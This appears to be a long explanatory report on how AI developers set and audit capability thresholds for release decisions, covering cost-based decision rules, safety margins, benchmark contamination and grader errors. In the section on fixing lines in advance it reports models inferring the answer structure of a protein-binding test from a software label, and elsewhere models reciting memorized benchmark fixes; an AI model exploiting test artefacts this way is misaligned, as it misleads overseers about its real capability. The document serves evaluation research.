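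Suppose an attack has five stages. An unskilled attacker succeeds at four of them 90% of the time and at the fifth only 10% of the time, so the whole attack works in 6.6% of attempts. A model that makes one of the easy stages certain to succeed raises the overall success rate to 7.3%. A model that raises the hard stage to 50% raises the overall rate to 33%. If the developer tolerates an overall rate of up to 20%, the line for the hard stage is about 30%.

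Google DeepMind selected its cyber challenges by looking for such bottlenecks. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved both of the simplest challenges, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones, and Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not significantly assist high-impact attacks. Overall, it solved 12 of the 50 challenges at least once. That share would have been higher if the set had contained more easy challenges, which is a good reason to set the threshold on the hard ones.

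The calculation assumes that a pass rate on tasks equals the chance of success in a real attack, and that attackers can't avoid the bottleneck. As Anterola and colleagues point out, an intruder may get in by tricking an employee or exploiting a flaw, so a low score on exploitation is less reassuring if the model is good at deception.

### A model already released

For a developer whose models trail the leaders, the simplest line is the score of a model that people already use. The Frontier Model Forum describes two such arguments. The developer can argue that its new model is weaker than one that is safe without safeguards, or that it is about as strong as one that particular safeguards have made safe and therefore needs similar safeguards. Anthropic made a similar argument when it compared Claude Opus 5 with Fable 5.

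In METR's example, the developer must know the reference model well and have no evidence from its use that it poses an unacceptable risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, and must not create new ways to cause harm. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another reference model or carry out a full assessment.

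METR also uses released models to decide what level of capability counts as dangerous. Its biology line is the performance of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had all adopted stronger safeguards because they could not exclude a serious risk. A model that does about as well on the same benchmarks counts as having reached the line unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, shows otherwise. This is practical, but the line will be in the wrong place if the developers were too cautious or acted too late.

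The main weakness of comparing models is that small increases can add up. Suppose a developer lets each new model score up to two points more than the last, because the difference is within the margin of error. After ten releases the score could be 20 points higher, although every model passed its comparison. Comparing every model with the same original model would prevent this. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers judge risk against a fixed point in the past, while others judge what a model adds to the risk that already exists. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers also disagree about the baseline for added risk, which makes their conclusions hard to compare.

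### What each mistake costs

None of these methods takes into account how bad it would be to get the decision wrong. Suppose a needless restriction costs 1 unit and a missed danger costs 20. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model is dangerous. If the developer restricts the model, the expected cost is 1 × (1 − p), because the restriction is needless only if the model is safe. If the developer releases it, the expected cost is 20 × p. Restricting is cheaper when:

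20p > 1 − p, so p > 1/21, or about 4.8%

If a miss is β times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + β). When β is 5 the cut-off is 17%, and when β is 100 it is 1%. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses the same formula to decide when a donated kidney should leave the normal order of allocation, and reports results for seven values of β fixed in advance. AI developers could do something similar, since nobody knows the right value.

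The rule assumes that restricting a dangerous model prevents all of the harm. If safeguards would prevent only half the harm, restricting the model saves 10 units instead of 20, and the cut-off rises to 1/11, or 9.1%.

### From a probability to a score

The rule gives a cut-off for the probability of danger, but a developer needs a cut-off for a test score. To convert one into the other, the developer has to know how often dangerous models and safe models each score above a given score.

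In a hypothetical test, 90% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones score above the line. Before the test, the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. Of these, 10 dangerous models and 720 safe ones score below the line, so a model with a low score has a 10 in 730 chance of being dangerous, or 1.4%. That is under 4.8%, so the developer can justify a release.

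If the chance that a model is dangerous is 40% before the test, then 400 of the 1,000 models are dangerous. Of the models that score below the line, 40 are dangerous and 480 are safe, so a model with a low score still has a 7.7% chance of being dangerous. The developer should therefore restrict the model, even though the test, the line and the score are the same.

With these error rates and costs, the test can change the decision only if the initial probability is between about 1.1% and 28.6%. Below that range the developer should release the model even after a high score, and above it the developer should restrict the model even after a low one.

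A developer with a higher initial probability can lower the line. Suppose that a lower line catches 97% of dangerous models but also 40% of safe ones. The total costs for 1,000 models are:

| Policy | 10% are dangerous | 40% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release every model | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Restrict every model | 900 | 600 |
| Restrict models above the original line | 380 | 920 |
| Restrict models above the lower line | 420 | 480 |

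The original line is slightly better when danger is unlikely. When danger is more likely, the lower line is the best of the four policies, and the original line is worse than restricting every model without a test. As AI improves, a developer has more reason to expect each new model to be dangerous, so a line that was sensible two years ago may now be too high, even if the test still works perfectly.

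The initial probability is a judgement based on factors such as the previous model's results and how much more computing power was used to train the new one. The test's error rates are also uncertain, because there are few models known to be dangerous to check them against. The example is most useful for finding which assumptions would change a decision.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same reasoning to calculate how much a reassuring result is worth. The answer depends on how well the test distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones. If 90% of dangerous models exceed the line but so do 85% of safe ones, a score below the line reduces a 10% chance of danger only to 6.9%, which is still too high to justify release under the 20-to-1 rule.

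Rare failures are harder still to exclude. In one of Kaur's examples, a model answers 520 harmful prompts with no harmful responses. If an unsafe model would fail on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%, this result lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 10% to 0.8%. If both rates are ten times lower, the same result lowers it only to 7.9%. Kaur concludes that ordinary benchmarks can give good evidence about common failures, but that developers need a different kind of evidence for the rarest ones.

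### Where the cost ratio comes from

The ratio of 20 to 1 is only an example, and choosing a real ratio requires an estimate of harm. Anterola and colleagues criticise companies for setting thresholds ad hoc and propose deriving them from expected harm, which is the number of attacks in a year times the chance that each succeeds times the damage from a successful attack. The harm due to AI is this total with the model minus the total without it.

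Their method also accounts for the type of release. It gives public access through a company's servers a baseline exposure of 1. Access for approved users has a lower figure, and publishing the model's weights, the numbers that define it, can have a higher one, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. If limited access cut the expected harm of a miss from 20 units to 2, and the loss from a needless restriction stayed the same, the cut-off would rise from 4.8% to 33%. A developer could therefore reasonably set a higher cut-off for a small group of vetted defenders than for general release.

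The estimates are very rough. Anterola and colleagues start from annual cybercrime damage of about $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and describe the other values in their cyber model as illustrative. For biology, they found too little evidence to produce a number. The Frontier Model Forum says capability thresholds are popular because developers can't yet estimate risk reliably, even though risk is the right thing to measure. The argument for estimating risk anyway, which *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also makes, is that capability alone gives an incomplete picture of risk, and that other people can test and challenge a threshold based on probabilities and harms.

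Where the line should be set also depends on whose losses count. A needless restriction loses the developer sales and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Most of the harm from a missed danger falls on people outside the company. A developer that counted only its own losses would therefore choose a lower cost ratio, and so a higher line, than the public would want. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the company for not explicitly linking its capability thresholds to that definition, and recommends that it state the greatest risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. Without that statement, outsiders cannot work out the cost ratio implied by OpenAI's decisions.

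### The safety margin

A developer that waits until a model reaches a dangerous level of capability may act too late. It may train a stronger model before the next round of tests, and it needs time to put safeguards in place. Users may also get more out of the model after release than the testers did. A safety margin is the distance between the dangerous level and the lower level at which the developer acts. Google's alert thresholds are meant to provide this margin.

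The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI law, requires developers that sign it to leave a margin for improvements in a model after its assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that may fail. They must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been, and estimate when their models will exceed the highest level of risk they have reached so far. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code in full.

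Suppose a developer believes that a model would be dangerous at a pass rate of 60%. The developer tests every four months and needs two months to install safeguards, so a model could improve for six months before the safeguards are in place. Scores have been rising by two points a month, and better tools usually add 10 points after release. The developer should act at 60 − (6 × 2) − 10, or 38%.

Now suppose scores rise as quickly as the best scores on SWE-Bench Pro did, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about seven points a month. The margin for six months of progress grows from 12 points to about 43, and the line falls to 7%, which almost any capable model would exceed. Testing monthly solves part of this problem, because the developer then has to allow for only three months of progress, and the line rises to 29%.

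This arithmetic works only if progress is steady, but real scores often jump when a new model appears. Testing at fixed points in development may therefore work better than testing by the calendar. METR gives the example of a light round of tests each time the effective computing power used in training doubles, and again after each later phase of training.

The allowance for better elicitation should depend on who might misuse the model. Goemans and colleagues think that limited elicitation effort may be enough when the worry is an unsophisticated attacker, but a state may have private training data that the testers lack. People who find better ways to use a model may also keep them secret, and a conservative line offers some protection against these hidden improvements. To estimate how large the allowance should be, a developer could compare earlier models' scores at release with the best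 scores anyone obtained from them six months later.

A developer that publishes a model's weights needs an especially wide margin, because it can't withdraw the model if the estimate proves wrong. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards later, though some harm may occur first.

Companies have usually described their margins in words rather than numbers. Under the policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic could release a model with its standard safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds in its abilities. Such wording leaves room for judgement when the evidence is uneven, but outsiders can't tell whether the margin shrank from one model to the next.

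### Should the developer fix the line in advance?

A developer that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to dismiss a bad result. If it published the threshold before the test, it has to explain any change. Kaur compares AI testing with early drug trials, in which regulators took the absence of side effects in small studies as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, they began to require trials large enough to detect such effects, with the plan registered beforehand. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also puts the choice of criteria before the assessment.

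Changing the tests can matter as much as changing the threshold. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a 2024 online discussion of the company's policy, includes Anthropic's explanation for replacing some of the tasks that the policy had specified for measuring a model's ability to act on its own. The company believed the new tasks were better, but acknowledged that the old policy could be read as requiring it to update the policy too. Even if the new tasks were better, critics had reason to object that Anthropic had replaced them without first updating the policy.

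The case against a fixed line is that tests fail in ways nobody foresees. OpenAI used to test whether models could pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and set the line at 30%. It did not tell the models that exactly one candidate in each set was right, but some versions of Astra inferred this from a label in the test's software. A model with that information could score about 20% by guessing. OpenAI retired the test. If it had promised to follow the 30% line whatever happened, it would have had to keep using a test it knew to be faulty.

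Saturation is more awkward, because the developer discards a test just as its models start to do well. Astra exceeded OpenAI's threshold on three of the four biology tests for the High level, and OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three because they may be saturated. That would leave one result above its threshold and one below, with no change in the model. OpenAI still treats Astra as High, so it has not used this to relax its safeguards, but a less careful company could.

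The usual compromise is to allow revisions but require a date and a reason for each. Under the EU code, developers must record how and why they changed their framework, with a version number, and must review it at least once a year. Anthropic keeps a public history of its policy. The entry for 31 March 2025 records that the company added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and split its threshold for AI research into two levels. When Anthropic dropped most of its pre-set levels in 2026, it published a long explanation that covered, among other things, what had gone wrong with the old approach.

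A record of changes deters quiet revisions, but it doesn't prevent self-serving ones. A developer can see a bad result, raise the line and publish a plausible reason the same day. This would be harder if a revised line applied only to the next model, and if the developer reported the current model's result under both the old line and the new one. OpenAI did part of this with Astra, publishing its scores on two retired biology tests one last time beside their old lines. The rule should be looser for changes that make a trigger more sensitive, since a developer that finds its line is too high shouldn't have to wait for another model before it acts.

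### One score in a larger argument

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies use several tests and other evidence to decide whether a model has reached a cyber threshold, since a single result is unlikely to be conclusive. It concedes that nobody yet knows which combination is enough, or how large an improvement counts as "significant" help to an attacker. The Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes capabilities as an indirect proxy for risk.

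The Forum's advice also suggests an order for using the different lines. Developers can first use the computing power spent on training to identify the models worth examining. They can then compare each one with a released model, which will usually clear those that are well behind the leaders. If the comparison doesn't clear a model, the developer can test whether it has the skills whose absence holds attackers back. If it does, the developer can simulate the attack to see how much the model would help and whether the planned safeguards are adequate.

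In the safety case that Goemans and colleagues describe, a low score supports only the claim that the model did no better than a cybersecurity apprentice on a particular set of tasks. Every other step in the argument needs separate evidence, and so does the threshold, which has to distinguish an apprentice from a beginner.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, but suggest that later work could attach probabilities. Suppose a safety argument needs five independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each. The chance that all five hold is 77%. If any of them fails, the model may still be safe, but the developer has to fall back on its initial estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous. If that estimate was 10%, the overall chance of danger is about 2.3%, which is below the 4.8% cut-off. If it was 40%, the overall chance is about 9%, and the developer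 should restrict the model or find better evidence for the weakest claim.

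## What happens to the score when a model is trained on similar tasks?

Developers train models on public code, records of repaired bugs, and thousands of automatically graded exercises, many of which resemble the tests used in release decisions. This usually raises the score. The model may have memorized answers, got better at one kind of task, or gained an ability it can use on other tasks, and a single pass rate doesn't show which.

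### Four kinds of exposure

Take the SWE-bench task about Django usernames that end in a stray line break. Training could have prepared a model for it in four ways:

- **The task and its answer.** The training data included the original issue and the change that fixed it.
- **The same repository.** The model had read other parts of Django's code, its documentation or its later versions.
- **Other tasks made by the same recipe.** The model had practised on issues from different projects, with hidden tests that fail before the fix and pass after it.
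- **The same skill.** The model had practised finding faults, editing files and checking the results in all sorts of programs.

The boundaries are not sharp. The tests for another Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, which OpenAI traces to the project's release notes. A model could learn this without seeing the task, but a programmer working only from the issue could not know it.

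General familiarity with a repository seems to help less than one might expect. In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 500 successful searches for particular functions, all in the 12 projects that SWE-bench uses. This gave it no advantage on SWE-bench. Training on one search from each of 500 projects worked better than training on 500 searches from seven projects. The researchers used only 50 of the easier SWE-bench tasks for this comparison, so they could have missed a small effect.

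### Practice without a leak

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a program grades each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to act as it did in the better attempts. The tasks must be ones a program can grade, but they don't need worked solutions, so a developer can use much the same software for training as for testing.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes one such training run. The researchers, who work at Surge AI, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model, on 1,700 tasks built by the company. Of these, 1,000 require a change to a real repository and have the same format as SWE-bench, and the other 700 require work in a command-line environment. The model made eight attempts at each task. Its reward for an attempt was the share of the requested checks that it passed, or zero if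 it broke anything that had worked before.

The training then compares attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose four attempts pass 3, 6, 9 and 12 of the 12 requested checks, but the last one also breaks an old test. The rewards are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0, which average 0.375. Training therefore encourages what the model did in the attempts that passed 6 and 9 checks and discourages what it did in the other two. Partial credit is useful on hard tasks because a model with a 10% chance of fully solving a task fails all eight attempts 43% of the time, and it would learn nothing from those attempts if only full solutions counted.

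Over nearly 14,000 attempts, a model can learn habits that are good for any programmer, such as meeting every stated requirement, leaving working code alone and writing its own tests because it cannot see the grader's. It may also learn habits that help only when a description lists every requirement and a program decides whether the work is done. A model can learn both kinds of habit without seeing the benchmark tasks in training. Mehta and colleagues checked every training task against the six benchmarks they later used and found no overlap.

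Developers usually try to keep test tasks out of the training data by searching for shared text. This search can't detect practice on the same recipe, because bugs in different projects share neither text nor a solution, and it also misses most equivalent tasks that are worded differently. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items so similar in substance to a test task that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They found at least one match for every task in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the competition site CodeForces. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces matches. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces matches and 0.6% of the MBPP matches.

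### Three parts of a gain

Suppose a model scores 40% on an old public test, on fresh tasks made by the same recipe, and on tasks from a different family. Its developer trains it further, and its score on the old test rises to 70%. The other two scores help to explain why:

| | Old tasks | Fresh tasks, same family | New family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| After training, if it mostly remembered answers | 70% | 45% | 42% |
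| After training, if it mostly learned the task family | 70% | 68% | 44% |
| After training, if it mostly gained general skill | 70% | 68% | 65% |

The gain on the new family estimates general skill. Any extra gain on fresh tasks from the old family suggests skill confined to that family, and any further gain on the old tasks suggests memory. If the model mostly remembered answers, its 30-point gain consists of 2 points of general skill, 3 of family-specific skill and 25 of memory. In the same order, the figures are 4, 24 and 2 if it mostly learned the family, and 25, 3 and 2 if it mostly gained general skill.

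Comparing scores across the three task sets works only if the sets are equally hard or the tester can correct for the difference. If the model scored 40% on the old tasks and 30% on the fresh ones before training, the fresh tasks are about 10 points harder. Scores of 70% and 60% after training would not suggest that it had memorized the old tasks. The correction fails if the model had already seen the old tasks before the extra training. Small differences may also be due to chance. With 100 independent tasks in each set, the difference between two scores near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points.

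Spiesberger and colleagues split MBPP in half, trained Olmo 3 on versions of one half, and tested it on both halves and on HumanEval, another set of short programming problems. Before this training, the model scored 46.4% on MBPP and 55.3% on HumanEval.

| Training material | Half used for training | Other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | +16.6 points | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| Equivalent tasks in another form | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |
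| Similar-looking tasks that were not equivalent | not applicable | +2.4 | −2.2 |

Training on exact copies of the test tasks mostly taught the model the answers. Training on equivalent tasks helped less on the problems it had practised but also improved its results elsewhere. Each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the smallest gains and losses may be noise.

The results were different for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems. Training on either exact copies or equivalent problems raised accuracy from 66% to between 86% and 88%, both on the half of MuSR that the researchers used for training and on the half they held back. Memory can't explain the gain on the held-back half. It is unclear how general the new skill was, because the model scored close to chance on a related comparison test both before and after training.

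Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a more realistic amount of exposure, with four equivalents of each practised problem among 10,000 training examples. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen MuSR problems than the same models trained without the equivalents. That gain is enough to raise a model's score from 42% to above a 50% threshold.

### Evidence of remembered answers

In February 2026 OpenAI reported a direct test of whether models had memorized tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, GPT-5 received the identifier, description, original fix and tests, then prompted GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for details. It had 15 turns with each model and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new detail about the task each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked whether GPT-5 had given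 the answer away in its prompts, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples that the company published.

All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini recited the username issue and its fix when GPT-5 gave it little more than the task's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from another task's code.

OpenAI showed that the models had memorized some answers, but it did not publish the share of tasks each model could reproduce, so the effect on their scores is unknown. A rough estimate can be made from the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, which make up 6.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If GPT-5.2 solved most of those 31 tasks by reproducing memorized answers, memorization would have added about as many points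 to its score as the best score gained in those six months.

OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. This is encouraging but doesn't rule out memorisation, since a model may have learned how to repair a particular bug during training without being able to reproduce the fix word for word.

A simpler check is to give a model the beginning of a test problem and ask it to write the rest. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that some Qwen models could do this for older maths sets but not for the newest one, while a Llama model could almost never do it for any set. Skill at maths would not help a model guess a problem's exact wording, so the drop on the newest set is good evidence that the Qwen models had seen the older ones.

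### What carries over to other coding tasks

Training on one kind of coding task can make a model worse at another. Xie and colleagues compared versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned by imitating successful attempts, mostly by stronger models:

| Training material | Fixing issues (SWE-bench Verified) | Writing tests (SWT-Bench Verified) | Building libraries (Commit-0 Lite) |
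|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| SWE-Gym: 491 attempts at fixing issues | 20.6% | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| SWE-smith: 5,016 attempts at fixing issues | 40.2% | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| Hybrid-Gym: 4,470 attempts at finding code and writing functions | 32.4% | 16.9% | 13.5% |

Training on SWE-Gym nearly tripled the model's score on SWE-bench but removed most of its ability to write tests. Training on SWE-smith did not have this side effect, so practice on a single task family is not always harmful. Hybrid-Gym contains no issue-fixing tasks, but training on it gave the model much of the skill needed to fix issues and the best results on the other two tests. The SWE-smith version would have won under a quality gate that used only SWE-bench, even if the customer mainly wanted a model to write tests.

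Mehta and colleagues found broader benefits. After training on the 1,700 tasks, Kimi K2.7 Code improved on all six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before | After | How it differs from the training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | Same format |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | Same format, unfamiliar harness |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | Larger new features |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% | Harder tasks, with internet access |
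| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0% | 7.6% | A revision of Terminal-Bench 3 |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% | Jobs that last for hours, unfamiliar harness |

The smallest gain was on SWE-Bench Pro, one of the benchmarks closest to the training tasks. A model that had learned only a format would probably have gained the most on such benchmarks. DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 3 and 4, and SWE-Marathon came out after the researchers had collected the training tasks. Together, the gains on these newer benchmarks are too large to put down to chance, although the SWE-Marathon gain was only four tasks out of 20.

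Before training, the model's median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one attempt, the model built almost everything but defined two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests and got no credit for the task. After training, it put them where the description required and passed all 137. When a grader accepts only complete solutions, a model that gets modestly better at checking its own work can raise its pass rate a lot.

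This is good evidence that practice can build general coding skill, but it comes from a single training run by the company that built the tasks. All six benchmarks give the model a clear goal and grade the result automatically, so a model could improve on all of them without getting better at deciding what a customer needs.

Google has made the broader claim that training in one field improved a model's work in another. In *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, it attributes Gemini 3.8 Flash's gains in coding and reasoning to "a number of innovations", including rigorous training in cybersecurity. It doesn't say how much the security training contributed or compare the model with a version trained without it. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the model builds on Gemini 3.7 Flash, which came out three weeks earlier, but comparing the two shows only the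 combined effect of everything Google changed in between. The claim is plausible, since finding a security flaw requires close reading of code, but Google has not shown that the security training caused the improvement.

Gemini 3.8 Flash's results also show how much a verdict on coding ability can depend on the choice of task family. In OpenAI's comparison of leading models, it scored 73.8% on DeepSWE and GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1%, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 19.1% and Astra 57.9%. Both models would pass a 50% threshold on DeepSWE, but only Astra would pass it on Terminal-Bench 4. This difference doesn't prove that either company trained its model for DeepSWE, because the two benchmarks test different kinds of work.

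### ExploitBench and the newer flaws

Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench was suspect partly because the model had once succeeded by recalling a different flaw from the one it was given. The 20 flaws in OpenAI's second set became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff, so its training data should not have included them. Astra scored 39.0% on this set.

The 61-point drop may not measure only how much Astra had remembered, because the two tests also score attempts differently, which could explain most of the drop or none of it. On the old set, one successful attempt out of five earned full marks for a flaw. The newer score appears to be an average over attempts, since 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8, which isn't a whole number. If Astra had a 39% chance per attempt on every new flaw, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 92% of them. If it always succeeded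 on some flaws and never on the others, its score would stay at 39% however many attempts it had.

The newer tasks are probably harder too. The old set tests V8 outside a full browser, while the new one requires a working attack on official Chrome releases. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow such an attack under the test's conditions, so 100% may be out of reach. GPT-5.6 Sol's score also fell, from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% with fewer limits on its run. Part of that drop comes from the loss of partial credit, and Sol may also have memorized old flaws. Still, the large drop in both models' scores suggests that harder tasks and stricter scoring explain part of the change.

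OpenAI could separate these causes by running Astra on the 41 old flaws under the new rules. If it scored 45%, memory and any remaining difference in difficulty would explain only about 6 points of the gap. If it scored 90%, they would explain about 51 points. The set of 20 is also small enough to leave wide uncertainty, since eight successes in 20 independent tasks would have a 95% Wilson interval of 22% to 61%.

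The new set is better evidence of Astra's real ability than of how much Astra remembered. Astra can't have learned the answers from accounts published after its cutoff, and the two unreported flaws it found had no published answers. The improvement was not confined to V8. On ExploitGym, which covers many programs, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. On FrontierCyber, Irregular found that Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard, roughly half of Astra's rate or less at each level.

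A new set of tasks needs its own threshold, because the old threshold reflects the difficulty and scoring of the old tasks. A developer that switched to the new test but kept a 50% threshold would have cleared Astra for release, even though OpenAI judged the model Critical.

### When practice creates the danger

Memorized answers can let a weak product pass a quality gate or falsely set off a capability trigger. Skill confined to one task family is harder to judge. A model that repairs only well-described Python bugs will disappoint customers who need other work done. But a model that exploits only V8 could still help someone attack Chrome, so its developer can't assume that such a narrow skill is harmless.

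Training on exploit tasks can also give a model the ability that the test is meant to detect. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), researchers trained a model with 14 billion parameters on records of attempts at security challenges. On InterCode-CTF, a set of educational challenges, the model scored 60.4% without this training, 58.2% after training on a tenth of the available challenges, and 73.6% after training on all of them. The gains were smaller on Cybench, which has professional-level challenges. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) also reports some transfer. A model trained on generated cryptography challenges improved on multiple-choice cryptography questions, a format not used in its training.

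Training on similar tasks may be how a model became dangerous, so evidence of that training is not enough to discount a high exploit score. The developer should have to show that the model fails on new tasks when given good tools and a generous budget.

A low score can understate a model's abilities if the model has had little training on similar tasks. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that further training could bring out abilities that its tests missed. This matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone with enough computing power can then train the model further. Before publishing the weights, the developer could train a copy of the model on exploit tasks and test that version too.

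Commercial pressure may also raise exploit ability unintentionally. If Google is right that security training improves coding, a company that wants its model to pass a coding threshold has a reason to do more security training. Google says it prioritized fixing vulnerabilities over exploiting them when it trained the Cyber version of Gemini 3.8 Flash. But it also trained that model to find vulnerabilities, which attackers also need to do.

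### Remedies and what they miss

Each of the usual remedies deals with some kinds of exposure and leaves others:

| Remedy | What it helps to exclude or reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Use tasks published after the training data ends | Memory of the task and its answer | Practice on older tasks made by the same recipe |
| Keep the tasks private | Memory of published answers | Practice on imitations of the tasks |
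| Keep replacing the tasks | Answers that leak over time | Skill confined to the family, and changes in difficulty |
| Rewrite existing tasks | Word-for-word recall | Memory of the underlying solution |
| Hold back a whole task family | Skill confined to the familiar family | Overlap between families that look different |
| Disclose training data and environments | Any exposure that an outsider can find | Anything the developer leaves out |

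A date cutoff has to cover every stage of training, including reinforcement learning late in development. It also has to account for when the answer became public, which may be earlier than the date on the task. For example, the fix for a software flaw may appear in public code before anyone announces the flaw.

Private tasks avoid this problem. SRE-Bench uses programs written for the test, so a model can't have read about them. But once the format is known, another company can write hundreds of similar tasks without seeing the originals, much as Surge AI's experts wrote new tasks in the format of SWE-bench. For tests that have to be public, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings. Canary strings are unique markers that let developers find the test files and remove them from training data, but a reworded copy may no longer contain the marker.

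Spiesberger and colleagues favour tests that are continually refreshed or that draw their tasks from a growing pool. The tester then has to keep the difficulty steady or adjust the threshold. If an older model that was trained on neither version scores 60% on the old test and 50% on the new one, a 50% threshold should fall to about 40%. A new version may also reuse most of the old tasks. Terminal-Bench 4, for example, is Terminal-Bench 3 with 8 tasks removed and 19 repaired, so it offers little protection against memorization of the earlier version.

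Rewriting the test problems takes less work, but experiments on MuSR suggest it may achieve little. Training on equivalent problems in a different form raised the model's score on the original test about as much as training on exact copies did, so a model that had seen the originals might do just as well on rewritten versions. On MBPP, exact copies raised scores on the problems used for training much more than equivalent tasks did, so rewriting might reveal more memorization there.

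Holding back a whole task family is the only item on the list that directly tests whether a skill carries over to other tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control benchmark, a test from the same field that the developer has not trained for, beside each main result. The model must score well above chance on the control, because otherwise an unchanged score is uninformative. The control must also differ enough from the main test. For example, when training on MBPP equivalents raised the HumanEval score, the model may have become better at programming in general, or the two benchmarks may be very similar. A control also loses its value if the developer uses it to choose between versions of a model.

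When a developer publishes its training data, outsiders can check for test tasks that its own filters missed. The published reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 included exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test tasks in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since corrected the error. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo is unusually contaminated, because outsiders can't inspect the data of companies that keep it secret.

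Publishing exploit training tasks in full would be unwise, since they could help other people train models to carry out attacks. A developer could instead show them in confidence to an outside evaluator, who would then know which task families to avoid in the test. The developer could still publish how many exploit tasks it used in training, which kinds of software they covered, and whether any had the same format as the tests used for the release decision.

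## How are the tasks and graders checked for errors?

A task may be impossible, its grader may reject good work or accept bad work, and a model may pass by a route that the designers never intended. Researchers look for these faults by auditing the test. A full audit has six steps:

1. Run a reference solution, which should pass, and an empty submission, which should fail.
2. Look for correct solutions that the grader rejects.
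3. Look for wrong solutions that the grader accepts.
4. Read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of attempts, for successes as well as failures.
5. Repair the faulty tasks and graders.
6. Rerun every model on the repaired test.

### What grader errors do to a pass rate

Suppose a model truly completes a share p of its attempts. The grader rejects a share a of the correct answers and accepts a share b of the wrong ones. The score that the developer sees is then:

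observed rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

If a model gets p = 70% of attempts right, and the grader rejects a = 10% of correct solutions and accepts b = 5% of wrong ones, the observed pass rate will be too low. In 1,000 attempts, the grader passes 630 of the 700 correct solutions and 15 of the 300 wrong ones, for an observed rate of 64.5%. With a threshold of 65%, a quality gate would block a product that should have cleared it by five points, and a capability trigger would miss a model that should have set it off.

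With this grader, the two errors cancel out when the true pass rate is one in three. The grader overstates lower rates and understates higher ones, so a true rate of 10% is measured as 13.5% and a true rate of 90% as 81.5%. Even a perfect model would score only 90%.

For a capability trigger with a low threshold, the most important error rate is how often the grader accepts wrong answers (b). A model with a true success rate of 2% would score 6.7% and cross a 5% threshold, mainly because the grader accepted wrong answers. How reliably the grader accepts correct answers (a) matters most for a quality gate with a high threshold.

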